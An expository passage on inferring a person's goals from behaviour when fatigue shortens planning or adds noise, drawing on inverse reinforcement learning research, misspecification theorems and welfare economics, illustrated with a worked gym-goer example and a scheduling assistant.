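All three activities are worth 2 units more than the couch, so noise affects attendance equally for all three and never pushes it below 50%. A short planning budget doesn't change attendance at the dance class, but it makes the person usually choose wrongly about the back class. An observer who assumed Boltzmann choices with β = 1 would conclude that the person values the back class 1.5 units less than the couch. If the budget were two steps on half the tired evenings and three on the rest, summing over budgets would give an attendance rate for the back class of 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 88%, or 53%.

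The dance class can't reveal the budget because its payoff is always within reach. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* by choosing decision trees that best reveal how far ahead a simulated person plans and how much they remember. No single tree was best by every measure. People can also differ in both planning depth and response noise, as *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* reports for older adults, so a model should allow for both.

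The table has the weakness noted earlier, that someone who doesn't care about tomorrow would behave exactly like someone who can't plan that far. An example from Jacob and colleagues suggests a partial solution. An agent heads for its favorite star when the route is easy to find, but settles for one it likes less when finding the route takes more search, even though the best route is no longer than before. Caring less about later rewards wouldn't explain this, because the delay hasn't changed.

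The observer could therefore offer the back class with the route already worked out on some evenings and with an awkward combination of buses to figure out on others, keeping the journey time the same. If attendance falls only on the evenings when the person has to work out the route, limited planning is the better explanation. This comparison wouldn't show whether the person was unable to work out the buses or unwilling to.

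Real errors depend heavily on the problem. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. Their data included 24.6 million amateur decisions. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or remaining time did. Random choice would also produce part of this pattern, because one of their measures of difficulty is the number of available moves that are blunders, and a player moving at random would choose a blunder more often when there are more of them.

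### Language games and chess

Jacob and colleagues also used human data, from 46,994 rounds of a language game in which a speaker describes one of three colors and a listener tries to pick it. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. A listener with a budget of zero takes "blue" literally, while one with a larger budget considers why the speaker didn't say "purple".

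In chess, the budget is the number of positions that a search program examines before choosing a move. The comparison model for chess varies how closely the search follows a player's likely first instinct, and the one for the language game is a Boltzmann model. Each model fits a separate distribution to each group of players or games.

| Prediction | Groups | Comparison model | Hidden budget |
|---|---|---|---|
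| Color the speaker meant | Player skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Color the speaker meant | Difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Color the listener picked | Player skill | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Color the listener picked | Difficulty | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Chess move | Player's rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Chess move | Opponent's rating | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Chess move | Time limit | 43.61% | 44.15% |

The budget model did slightly worse in both rows that group the language games by difficulty. Its advantage in chess is about one standard error of a single model's accuracy. Both models were tested on the same 12,040 moves, so the difference is somewhat more certain than that comparison implies.

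The inferred budgets rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. In the language game, the fitted budget was zero for the weakest players and a mixture for stronger ones.

But these tests provide little evidence about inferring goals. The chess model assumes that everyone wants to win, and it learns how good each position is before it fits any budgets. Working out which color a speaker meant is a small case of inferring a goal from human behavior, but the budget made almost no difference there.

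### A budget that carries over

Each person draws a new budget before every choice, so a short budget tonight gives the observer no information about tomorrow's beyond what they already know about that person. But fatigue carries over from one choice to the next. One remedy is to let the budget depend on a running total. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) uses a simple model in which fatigue rises steadily during work and decays exponentially during rest. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) uses a similar model for sleep, with a reserve that drains at a constant rate while someone is awake and refills when they sleep.

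For the gym-goer, let $F_t$ be fatigue at the end of workday $t$, $w_t$ the hours worked that day and $h_t$ the hours of rest before it:

$$F_t = F_{t-1}\,e^{-r h_t} + g\,w_t$$

The chance of a two-step budget then rises with $F_t$, for example as $1/(1+\exp(-2(F_t-1.5)))$. Suppose the person works 10 hours a day with $g$ = 0.1 and $r$ = 0.05, starts Monday fully rested, and has the weekend off.

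| Evening | Fatigue | Chance of a two-step budget | Goes to the gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 27% | 81% |
| Tuesday | 1.50 | 50% | 75% |
| Wednesday | 1.74 | 62% | 72% |
| Thursday | 1.87 | 68% | 71% |
| Friday | 1.93 | 70% | 70% |
| Sunday | 0.17 | 7% | 86% |

A model with independent budgets would predict the same attendance every evening. The new version needs few extra parameters if the observer knows the person's hours, because $F_t$ can then be computed from $g$ and $r$. Without a record of hours, the observer would have to track fatigue as a hidden state, using the forward and backward passes described in the previous section.

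No published study appears to have fitted a budget like this while also inferring goals. *CANINE* (2026), which trains people to use a robot guide dog, includes a simulated learner who gets slower after too much recent practice, but it doesn't infer what the learner wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows capacity to change, but it assumes that the person's estimates of value keep getting closer to the truth. That assumption doesn't fit fatigue, because a tired person's mistakes come back every week.

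Professional chess, where the goal is hardly in doubt, provides some evidence that fatigue limits planning or skill. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, analyzed more than 100,000 moves from professional tournaments. They compared each player's move with the choice of a chess program of similar strength in the same position, and used a far stronger program to judge both. As games went on, players became less likely to improve on the weaker program's move, which Strittmatter and colleagues attribute to fatigue. Players also decided faster when fatigued, so some of the decline may reflect haste instead of a reduced ability to look ahead.

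### Letting planning depth depend on the situation

How far ahead someone plans also depends on the situation. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* found that people who touched a moving sequence of disks to collect points looked further ahead when the task was easier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built this into IRL. Its method learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up the rewards over a different number of steps. A second model, the router, sets each policy's weight in each situation.

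They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most likely action was the one the person took.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, with weights fixed in each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several depths, with weights that vary by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
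| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting planning depth vary improved predictions in both tasks, but plain imitation predicted people's behavior even better. The new method changed the inferred goals very little. Its rewards correlated with those from standard IRL at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task, not much lower than the correlation between repeated runs of a single method.

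Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it with time pressure. Such a test is needed because the way depth changed near other cars on the highway was only weakly reproducible between training runs. The policies also include a learned estimate of what happens after the last step they add up, so even a shallow planner takes some account of the future. Similarly, a tired gym-goer may not think through tomorrow but still remember that gym evenings usually turn out well.

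The router's inputs describe the road but not the driver's condition. Adding the hours since the driver's last break would be a fairly direct way to account for fatigue.

### Estimating each person's skill

Other models don't describe how planning fails and simply estimate how good each person is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone is trying to follow the same good policy $\pi^*$ and sometimes acts at random instead:

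$$P_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and $\rho_i(s)$ is person $i$'s skill, from 0 to 1, in situation $s$. This skill depends on how well the person's abilities match what the situation requires.

This lets the method combine people's strengths. In a simulation with three tasks in a row, each demonstrator was an expert at one task and followed the expert policy only 10% of the time in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.58, and the learned policy scored 0.80. With real chess endgames, the method ranked five groups of players correctly by strength, though its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

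An observer who knows on which evenings the gym-goer was tired could treat the tired and rested gym-goer as two demonstrators. But different combinations of policy and skill can fit the same record exactly. The good policy might be to go 88% of the time, with a skill of 1 when rested and 0.32 when tired, or it might be to go every evening, with skills of 0.76 and 0.24. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the policy can be recovered under certain conditions, including that the observer already knows which abilities each situation requires.

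That method learns only what to do, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) extends the idea to learning rewards, which represent what people want. In its model, each person has their own consistency $\beta_i$ and acts on the true reward $R$ plus a personal error $\epsilon_i$. Choices depend only on $\beta_i(R + \epsilon_i)$, so adding a unit to the true reward of the gym and subtracting it from everyone's error leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore prove that the true reward achieves the best fit, but not that it is the only reward to do so.

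With β at 1, the gym-goer acts as if the gym were worth 2 units when rested and 0.5 when tired. An observer who assumes that the gym-goer makes no errors when rested would infer a true value of 2. If the observer instead assumes that errors average out over the two states, the inferred value is 1.25.

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) found that an observer that assumed all the simulated people had the same preferences misjudged their skill, and that more data didn't help. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in experiments that when the designer fixes β in advance, a value that is slightly too low does less harm than one that is too high.

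### When mistakes reveal more than good decisions

Limited capacity can make goals easier to infer. A person who always took the best option would go to the gym every evening, whether the gym was worth 0.5 or 5 units more to them than the couch. Someone with a β of 1 would go 62% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so we can infer how much more they value the gym from how often they skip it.

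Short planning can also help reveal people's goals. Suppose three people visit the same gym. One takes a dance class for that evening's pleasure, one takes a back class for a healthier back, and one does the usual workout for a mixture of the two. All three go on 88% of the evenings when they are rested, so their attendance doesn't distinguish their goals. When they are tired and can plan only two steps ahead, the person who takes the dance class still goes 88% of the time, but the one who does the usual workout goes 62% of the time and the one who takes the back class goes 18%.

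*Human irrationality* demonstrates this effect in simulations, including one of a driver merging between two cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four possible reward functions, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and merged normally otherwise. That gave the observer about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* similarly found that people who are still learning can reveal differences in goals that people with settled habits don't.

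The benefit depends on having a suitable model of the person's limits. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, treating a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior. But knowing the kind of bias, without its strength, was often enough to do better than the Boltzmann model. For shortsighted people, even assuming the wrong kind of shortsightedness worked better than the Boltzmann model. For example, the observer could assume a steep discount rate for someone who in fact stopped planning after a few steps.

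## Checking a fitted model for wrong assumptions

A fitted model can predict a person's choices well and still be wrong about what they want. *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly on 99% of days. A model with the correct goal could predict every day correctly, but if a few of its details were wrong, it might miss two days and score 98%. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong goal.

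More detailed predictions might expose the mistake, since someone studying for an exam reads differently from someone reading for fun. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but warn that models of an underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted less accurately than cruder models. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the models that best predicted the next word treated text as a sequence. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the goal. For the gym-goer, a few evenings with an unusual offer may matter more than a year of ordinary ones.

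### Putting things off

In another example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1 unit whichever day she does it, and the reward for finishing shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never.

Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's choices. One allows only for random error. After she has waited six days, it gives a probability near 1 that finishing is worth less to her than the effort it takes. When she finishes on the last day, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because this model can fit the whole record only by treating her behavior as very random. The other model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and it never gives a high probability that Alice doesn't care about finishing.

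People who finish a task at the last minute don't necessarily discount hyperbolically. Heidhues and Strack point out in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) that a patient person also has reason to wait if the cost of the task varies, because tomorrow may be easier. In one of their examples, two people have ten days to pay a parking fine. One has no bias toward the present, while the other gives all future costs 70% of their proper weight. With suitable distributions of daily costs, their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than 1%.

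In another example, a person without present bias has five days to do a task whose value varies uniformly between −1 and 1. The analyst knows the average and spread of these values but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. Depending on the assumed shape, the analyst estimates that the person gives the future a weight between 0.56 and 0.82, when the true weight is 1. Some of the wrong models fit the data almost perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the mistake.

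Tiredness is an obvious reason for a task to be harder on some evenings than others. If a model of procrastination leaves it out, as both models of Alice do, researchers can wrongly infer that someone is impatient when they are waiting for an evening when they are less tired.

### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

Some wrong assumptions do little damage. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified which ones leave the important features of the inferred goals intact. A wrong β is one of these, because it multiplies every value by the same factor, which doesn't change the order of the options. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about β.

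This reassurance holds only if β is wrong by the same factor for every choice. If tiredness lowers β and the observer ignores it, the values inferred from tired and rested evenings shrink by different amounts, and the person who is tired most evenings again looks less keen.

The Boltzmann model also identifies the best options correctly for anyone who chooses them most often. This includes the noisy gym-goer, who still goes on 62% of tired evenings, but not the tired person who plans only two steps ahead and attends the back class 18% of the time.

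Other small mistakes can do much more harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the function ranks all policies correctly. They prove that if the observer assumes a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, the error can reach 0.5 for some reward functions. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

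Suppose, for example, that a gym workout takes 96 units of effort tonight and brings 100 units of benefit tomorrow, and the person gives tomorrow a weight of 0.95. The workout is worth 95 − 96 = −1 relative to staying on the couch, so they go 27% of the time. An observer who assumes a weight of 0.92 can match that figure by inferring an effort of 93 units, since 92 − 93 is also −1. But with the person's actual weight, the inferred effort makes the workout worth 95 − 93 = 2, which wrongly ranks the gym above the couch.

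The error here is the mistake in the weight, 0.03, multiplied by the later benefit. With the usual benefit of 3.5 units, the error would be only about 0.1. A tiny mistake in the weight becomes serious when large amounts nearly cancel, and the theorem covers every possible reward function, including those where this happens. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such reward functions might help, but the observer would have to be sure of not ruling out the true one.

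They also prove that people with nearly identical behavior can have very different goals. Someone who values the gym 0.01 units more than the couch goes to the gym 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it 0.01 units less goes 49.75% of the time. Confusing them does almost no harm because neither has much at stake. The mistake would matter more for someone so exhausted that β had fallen to 0.05, who would go 52.5% of the time if the gym were worth 2 units more than the couch and 47.5% of the time if it were worth 2 units less.

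### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too prove that, in the worst case, an observer can get a person's goals badly wrong even when the person behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes. In their proof, however, the person's behavior differs from the observer's assumptions at precisely the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

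Their main result gives conditions that prevent this. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the person's true goals and $\tilde\theta$ the observer's estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's actual ones. The constant $c$ is how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the goals change. The result requires $c$ to be above zero for both the person's behavior and the assumed model, a condition called strong log-concavity. It also requires a single set of goals to fit the data best.

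The error can be large even when it stays in proportion. For the gym-goer who is tired on 90% of evenings, a model that ignores fatigue has a divergence of 0.18. If the gym's value lies between 0 and 3, $c$ is about 0.045, and the bound allows an error of up to 2.8 units. The actual error is 1.4 units when the true value is 2.

Hong and colleagues used simulations to test how errors in the model of a person affect the inferred goal. In small gridworlds, simulated people could stop at a nearby reward or risk a longer route past lava to a better one. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred goal grew steadily with the error in the model, without sudden jumps.

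Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. The observer had to infer the pad's location. The inferred location became more accurate as the researchers shifted the assumed model of the player from a near-perfect pilot toward an imitation of the actual players.

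This is encouraging, but the experiment moved the model directly toward the players' real behavior. A modeler who adds a plausible fatigue effect can't be sure that it brings the model closer to how people really behave. As the discussion of effect sizes showed, correcting for a large effect that doesn't exist can be worse than making no correction.

The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other because they concern different guarantees. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward function and judge success by whether policies are ranked correctly. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for one identifiable set of goals, under a condition that excludes the worst cases, and measure error as the distance between numerical values. By that measure, the people who value the gym at 0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same. Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions usually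 fit equally well, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

An observer can't tell from the fit alone whether the inferred reward function is the person's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of behavior still yields a well-defined reward function, which may differ from the person's.

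### Learning the biases from data

An observer could try to learn how people plan instead of assuming a particular bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using twelve kinds of simulated people in randomly generated mazes. Some were shortsighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of the twelve kinds also made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how these simulated people planned, and judged the inferred goals by how much reward someone would earn by pursuing them with perfect planning.

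On average, assuming perfect choices earned 67% of the possible reward, and assuming Boltzmann choices earned 80%. Learning the planner earned 90% when the network first trained on people whose goals were known, and 85% when no goals were known but the network started out as an optimal planner. The worst failures came from ignoring noise. Assuming perfect choices earned 87% when the person was optimal, but only 8.5% when the person planned equally well but sometimes chose at random.

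The results for the optimal person also show how poorly prediction can reflect the quality of the inferred goals:

| Method | Moves predicted in new mazes | Possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and goals learned together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Planner learned from people with known goals | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Planner started as optimal, then adjusted | 62.8% | 86.2% |
| Exact planning formula instead of a network | 25.7% | 98.1% |

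The method that predicted moves best earned almost nothing, while the one that predicted them worst earned the most. Exact prediction is difficult because several moves are often equally good. Learning from scratch earned the same 2.6% for all twelve kinds of people, which suggests that the network fitted the behavior with the planner and left the goals more or less arbitrary. Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases helps, but that replacing exact planning with a neural network loses more than it gains.

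A newer method has largely removed that loss. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer goals directly from behavior, using examples in which the goals are known. The network scored close to the maximum on the same kinds of simulated people. In a robot task, it could also learn where an object should go from gestures that only reached toward the spot.

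The method works only if people behave the same way during training and use, so a network trained on rested people may not work on tired ones. It also needs training examples in which the person's true goal is known. Researchers could assign goals to tired and rested volunteers, but fatigue may affect how people pursue assigned goals differently from how it affects their pursuit of goals they choose themselves.

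In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) specify one kind of bias, limited attention, and estimate it from behavior. Their large-scale test used artificial drivers in traffic scenes recorded on real roads. A fatigue model could similarly assume the form of the effect and learn its size, but it would then be important to check whether the assumed form is right.

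### Recover known values from simulated data

This check comes first because it needs no real data. The observer simulates people with known goals and fatigue effects, each for as many evenings as the real record contains, and fits the model to each person. If the estimates cluster around one number whatever the true value is, or are consistently too high or too low, the model can't support conclusions about a real person.

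The observer should then simulate data with an effect that the model leaves out. Suppose tiredness cuts β to 0.25, but the fitted model assumes that it only adds extra effort. The simulated record includes equal numbers of the three offers used earlier and enough rested evenings to establish what each offer is worth. The best-fitting extra effort is about 1.2 units.

| Attendance when tired | Good film at home | Usual choice | Treat at the gym |
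|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| Fitted model | 23% | 68% | 94% |

Average attendance is 62% in both rows, so an observer who checked only the average would see a perfect match. The observer can find the problem by comparing the rows for each offer separately.

### Predict tired evenings from rested ones, then the reverse

With real data, the observer can estimate the person's goals from rested evenings and use those goals to predict what the person does on tired evenings. This prediction also requires a fatigue effect, which the observer estimates from one activity and tests on others.

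Suppose the person plans only two steps ahead when tired, but the observer assumes a higher effort penalty instead. The observer estimates an extra penalty of 1.5 units from the usual workout and applies it to the dance and back classes.

| | Dance class | Usual workout | Back class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired, predicted from rested evenings | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Tired, actual | 88% | 62% | 18% |
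| Rested, predicted from tired evenings | 97% | 88% | 50% |
| Rested, actual | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The predictions for the usual workout match the observed behavior because the observer used that workout to set the fatigue effect. The other predictions for tired evenings are too low when the benefit comes tonight and too high when it comes tomorrow. This pattern suggests a limit on planning or a loss of interest in the future. If the errors had no pattern, the observer might suspect that the record of when the person was tired was unreliable.

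### Shuffle the work history

If long workdays cause the tiredness, randomly shuffling the work hours across evenings should make the inferred fatigue effect disappear. In the earlier example, the person goes to the gym 80% of the time after a short stretch without a break and 65% after a long one. With 125 evenings of each kind, about 95% of random shuffles would give a gap of less than 11 percentage points in either direction, so the actual gap of 15 points is larger than shuffling would usually produce.

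The model fails the check if its fatigue effect is about as large after shuffling. This could easily happen if the hidden state is flexible, because the model can then label any run of missed sessions "tired" whatever the person's hours were.

The test result also depends on how the observer shuffles the hours. Suppose the person works late every Thursday and also watches a favorite series that night. Shuffling hours across the whole week would remove the apparent fatigue effect, so the model would seem to pass. Swapping hours only among Thursdays keeps low Thursday attendance linked to long hours, which shows that a weekly routine could explain the result. Even if the model passes this stricter test, the effect may reflect something else that comes with long hours, such as a deadline.

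### Compare shared goals with separate goals

If separate goals score clearly better in the comparison described earlier, the shared-goal version has failed, but the person may still want the same things when tired. In the example of the three classes, the person's goals never change. Yet over 300 evenings, split equally between the classes and between tired and rested evenings, the version with separate goals would typically beat the version with shared goals and an effort cost by about 9 points on the Bayesian information criterion. Before accepting that someone wants different things when tired, the observer should try shared goals with a shorter planning budget.

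### Vary the assumed size of the fatigue effect

The last check is to change the prior on the fatigue effect and see how far the inferred goal moves. Suppose the person is tired on every recorded evening and goes to the gym on 62% of them. With β = 1, the gym is worth 0.5 units more than the couch on those evenings. To find this difference when the person is rested, the observer has to add back the extra effort they think tiredness caused.

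| Assumed rise in effort cost | Inferred value of the gym when rested |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 |

All three rows fit the record equally well, so the assumption about tiredness determines the inferred goal. If the scheduling assistant moves a phone call only when the gym is worth more than 1 unit, it would keep the call where it is under the smallest assumed effect of tiredness and move it under the other two.

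A prior that allows a range of effects reflects the uncertainty better but doesn't solve the problem. With the prior suggested earlier for long exertion, centered on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the inferred value after 1,000 tired evenings is 1.1, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.1. A million more tired evenings would hardly narrow that interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the prior.

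Rested evenings narrow the range of inferred values. The table shows how much the inferred value changes when the observer moves the center of the prior from 0.1 to 1.5 while keeping the standard deviation and the 1,000 tired evenings the same.

| Rested evenings in the record | Change in the inferred value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 0.2 |

If the data include no rested evenings, any change in the prior shifts the inferred goal by the full amount. The observer should then report the range of inferred values instead of a single number, and collect data from some rested evenings before letting an assistant act on the result.

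## Deciding which state's choices represent the person's goals

Suppose the observer has found the right model of the gym-goer, in which tiredness lowers the gym's advantage from 2 units to 0.5, which cuts attendance from 88% to 62%. Choices alone still can't settle whether that lost advantage is a mistake to correct or a wish to respect, so someone has to make a normative assumption.

### Four answers

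An assistant could infer a person's goals from what they choose when rested, because a rested person compares the options more carefully and is more likely to think about tomorrow. If someone picks the gym when rested and the couch when tired, the couch then looks like a lapse. But the rested choice is about exercising while rested, so enjoying the gym on a free Saturday doesn't show whether the person wants to go after a double shift.

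Averaging over states, weighted by how often each one occurs, avoids having to choose a single state. If someone is tired on 90% of evenings, it would be odd to consider only what they want on the other 10%. The gym is worth 0.5 to them when tired and 2 when rested, so its average value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.65. But an easier job that left them tired on only 10% of evenings would raise the average to 1.85 without changing what they want in either state.

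The assistant could instead count the extra effort as a real drawback. Exercise is harder when you're tired, and a tired body may need the rest. On this view, the gym really is worth 2 on rested evenings and 0.5 on tired ones. But the observer infers the effort from what the person does before the workout, so the estimate includes any dread that would vanish ten minutes in.

The assistant could also ask the person, when they are rested, what they want to happen on tired evenings. They can draw distinctions that no model contains, such as going after a long day at a desk but never after a night shift. But a rested person may misremember how tiredness feels, or describe the person they would like to be. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips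 of a vehicle earning and losing points. In some settings, changing only the question moved people's answers toward a particular way of judging the clips.

The table applies these rules to the scheduling assistant, which can free an evening by moving a phone call, at a loss of 1 unit. The expected gain is the gym's value under the rule multiplied by the chance that the person goes.

| Rule | Expected gain, tired evening | Expected gain, rested evening | When the assistant moves the call |
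|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rested choices | 1.24 | 1.76 | Every evening |
| Average over states, tired 90% of the time | 0.40 | 0.57 | Never |
| Average over states, tired 10% of the time | 1.15 | 1.63 | Every evening |
| Count effort as a real cost | 0.31 | 1.76 | Rested evenings only |
| Ask on reflection | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer | When the person has said to |

For the mostly tired person, averaging does badly even on rested evenings, when every other rule based on choices would move the call.

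### Harm in both directions

The choice of state matters more if the assistant can do more than move a call. Suppose it can ensure that the person always goes by arranging for a friend to turn up at the door. After a double shift, exercise might take 3 extra units of effort instead of 1.5, which makes going worth −1. Left alone, the person would go 27% of the time. An assistant that relies on the person's rested choices would get them to go every time and record a gain of 2 units each evening, when the person actually lost 1.

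An assistant can just as easily make the opposite mistake. The back-strengthening class from earlier is worth 2 units more than the couch, but a tired, shortsighted person chooses it only 18% of the time. An assistant that concludes from this that the person doesn't want the class would stop booking it and suggest a film. The person would lose 2 units each time and regret it in the morning.

When the assistant doesn't know whether the person needs rest or has forgotten about tomorrow, a sensible compromise is to make a booking that reminds them and that they can cancel with one tap. This isn't neutral, though, because tired people may accept the default.

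### When choices conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a rule for ranking options when a person's choices change with the circumstances. The rule counts option $x$ as better than option $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If the person sometimes chooses each when both are available, the rule doesn't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that a series of improvements under this rule never leads back to the starting option. They also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

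Applied literally, the rule doesn't rank going to the gym above staying home, because the person stays home on 12% of rested evenings. If we ignore random slips and use the fitted values, the gym ranks higher in both states. But going to the gym with the call moved is worth 1 unit more than staying home when the person is rested and 0.5 units less when they are tired. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether to move the call, which is the one decision the assistant has to make.

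Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard some choices before applying the rule, such as those a person made while confused or manipulated. They want the analyst to state the reasons openly and, where possible, to base them on objective criteria. Discarding every choice made while tired would amount to trusting the ones made while rested. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute, which patterns of choice can't resolve, about people who change their minds as a reward gets closer. Some would trust the earlier choice because the person was further from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment.

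Their treatment of hunger is more helpful for thinking about fatigue. Some conditions, such as which option is the default, affect a choice without changing what the options are worth. Hunger is different, according to a footnote in the 2008 working-paper version, because it matters to a person's welfare. Eating when hungry and eating when full are then different options, and preferring one to the other involves no conflict. If fatigue is like hunger, the same is true of exercising when tired and exercising when rested, which supports counting the effort as a real burden.

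But fatigue can be part of both the experience and the choice. To tell the two apart, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. Your legs would feel just as heavy on the treadmill if a friend had chosen the workout, so that heaviness is part of the experience. Muddled thinking at six o'clock is part of the choice, because it would no longer matter if someone else decided.

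The person can judge an evening workout with a clear head by deciding at breakfast. Suppose they do this on days that are sure to be tiring. If they act as if the gym were worth 0.5, they count the extra effort of exercising while tired even when they are rested, and the assistant should count it too. If they act as if it were worth 2, the lower value they show in the evening probably comes from deciding while tired. This test is only as reliable as their ability to predict at breakfast how a tired workout will feel.

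An assistant might try to avoid the problem by measuring people's well-being instead of looking at their choices. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being and inferring it from choices both have serious conceptual difficulties, and he prefers to define welfare directly in terms of choice.

### Users with an impulsive side

Online services face a version of this problem with people who keep scrolling when they would rather stop. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. They assume, rather than infer from behavior, that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones.

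After each item, such as a video, the user's reflective side still wants more with probability $q$. Each item is worth $v$ on average while that lasts and nothing afterward, and it always costs $W$ in time. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. If the user visits at all, the expected session length and value are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

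A user who expects $S$ to be negative stays away. The table shows what happens with $v$ = 1.5 and $W$ = 1.

| $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

A session of six items can be worth either 1.5 or 3 units to the user, and a service that records only session length can't tell which. If the service can only make its content more tempting, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. If the content becomes any more tempting than that, the user quits, although session length had only risen until then.

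In the model, content that is hard to stop watching can also be more enjoyable on reflection, so appealing to impulse isn't always bad for the person. The same caution applies to a tired person's choices, since an evening on the couch may be both impulsive and good.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies whether users can teach an engagement-maximizing algorithm what they really want by refusing tempting content. Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it benefits only users who look far enough ahead. Suppose the content a user values on reflection is worth 3 and the tempting content is worth 2. If other users' habits make the algorithm favor tempting content, this user has to look more than 3 / (3 − 2), or 3, interactions ahead. Users who don't look far enough ahead end up following the algorithm's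 goal instead of their own.

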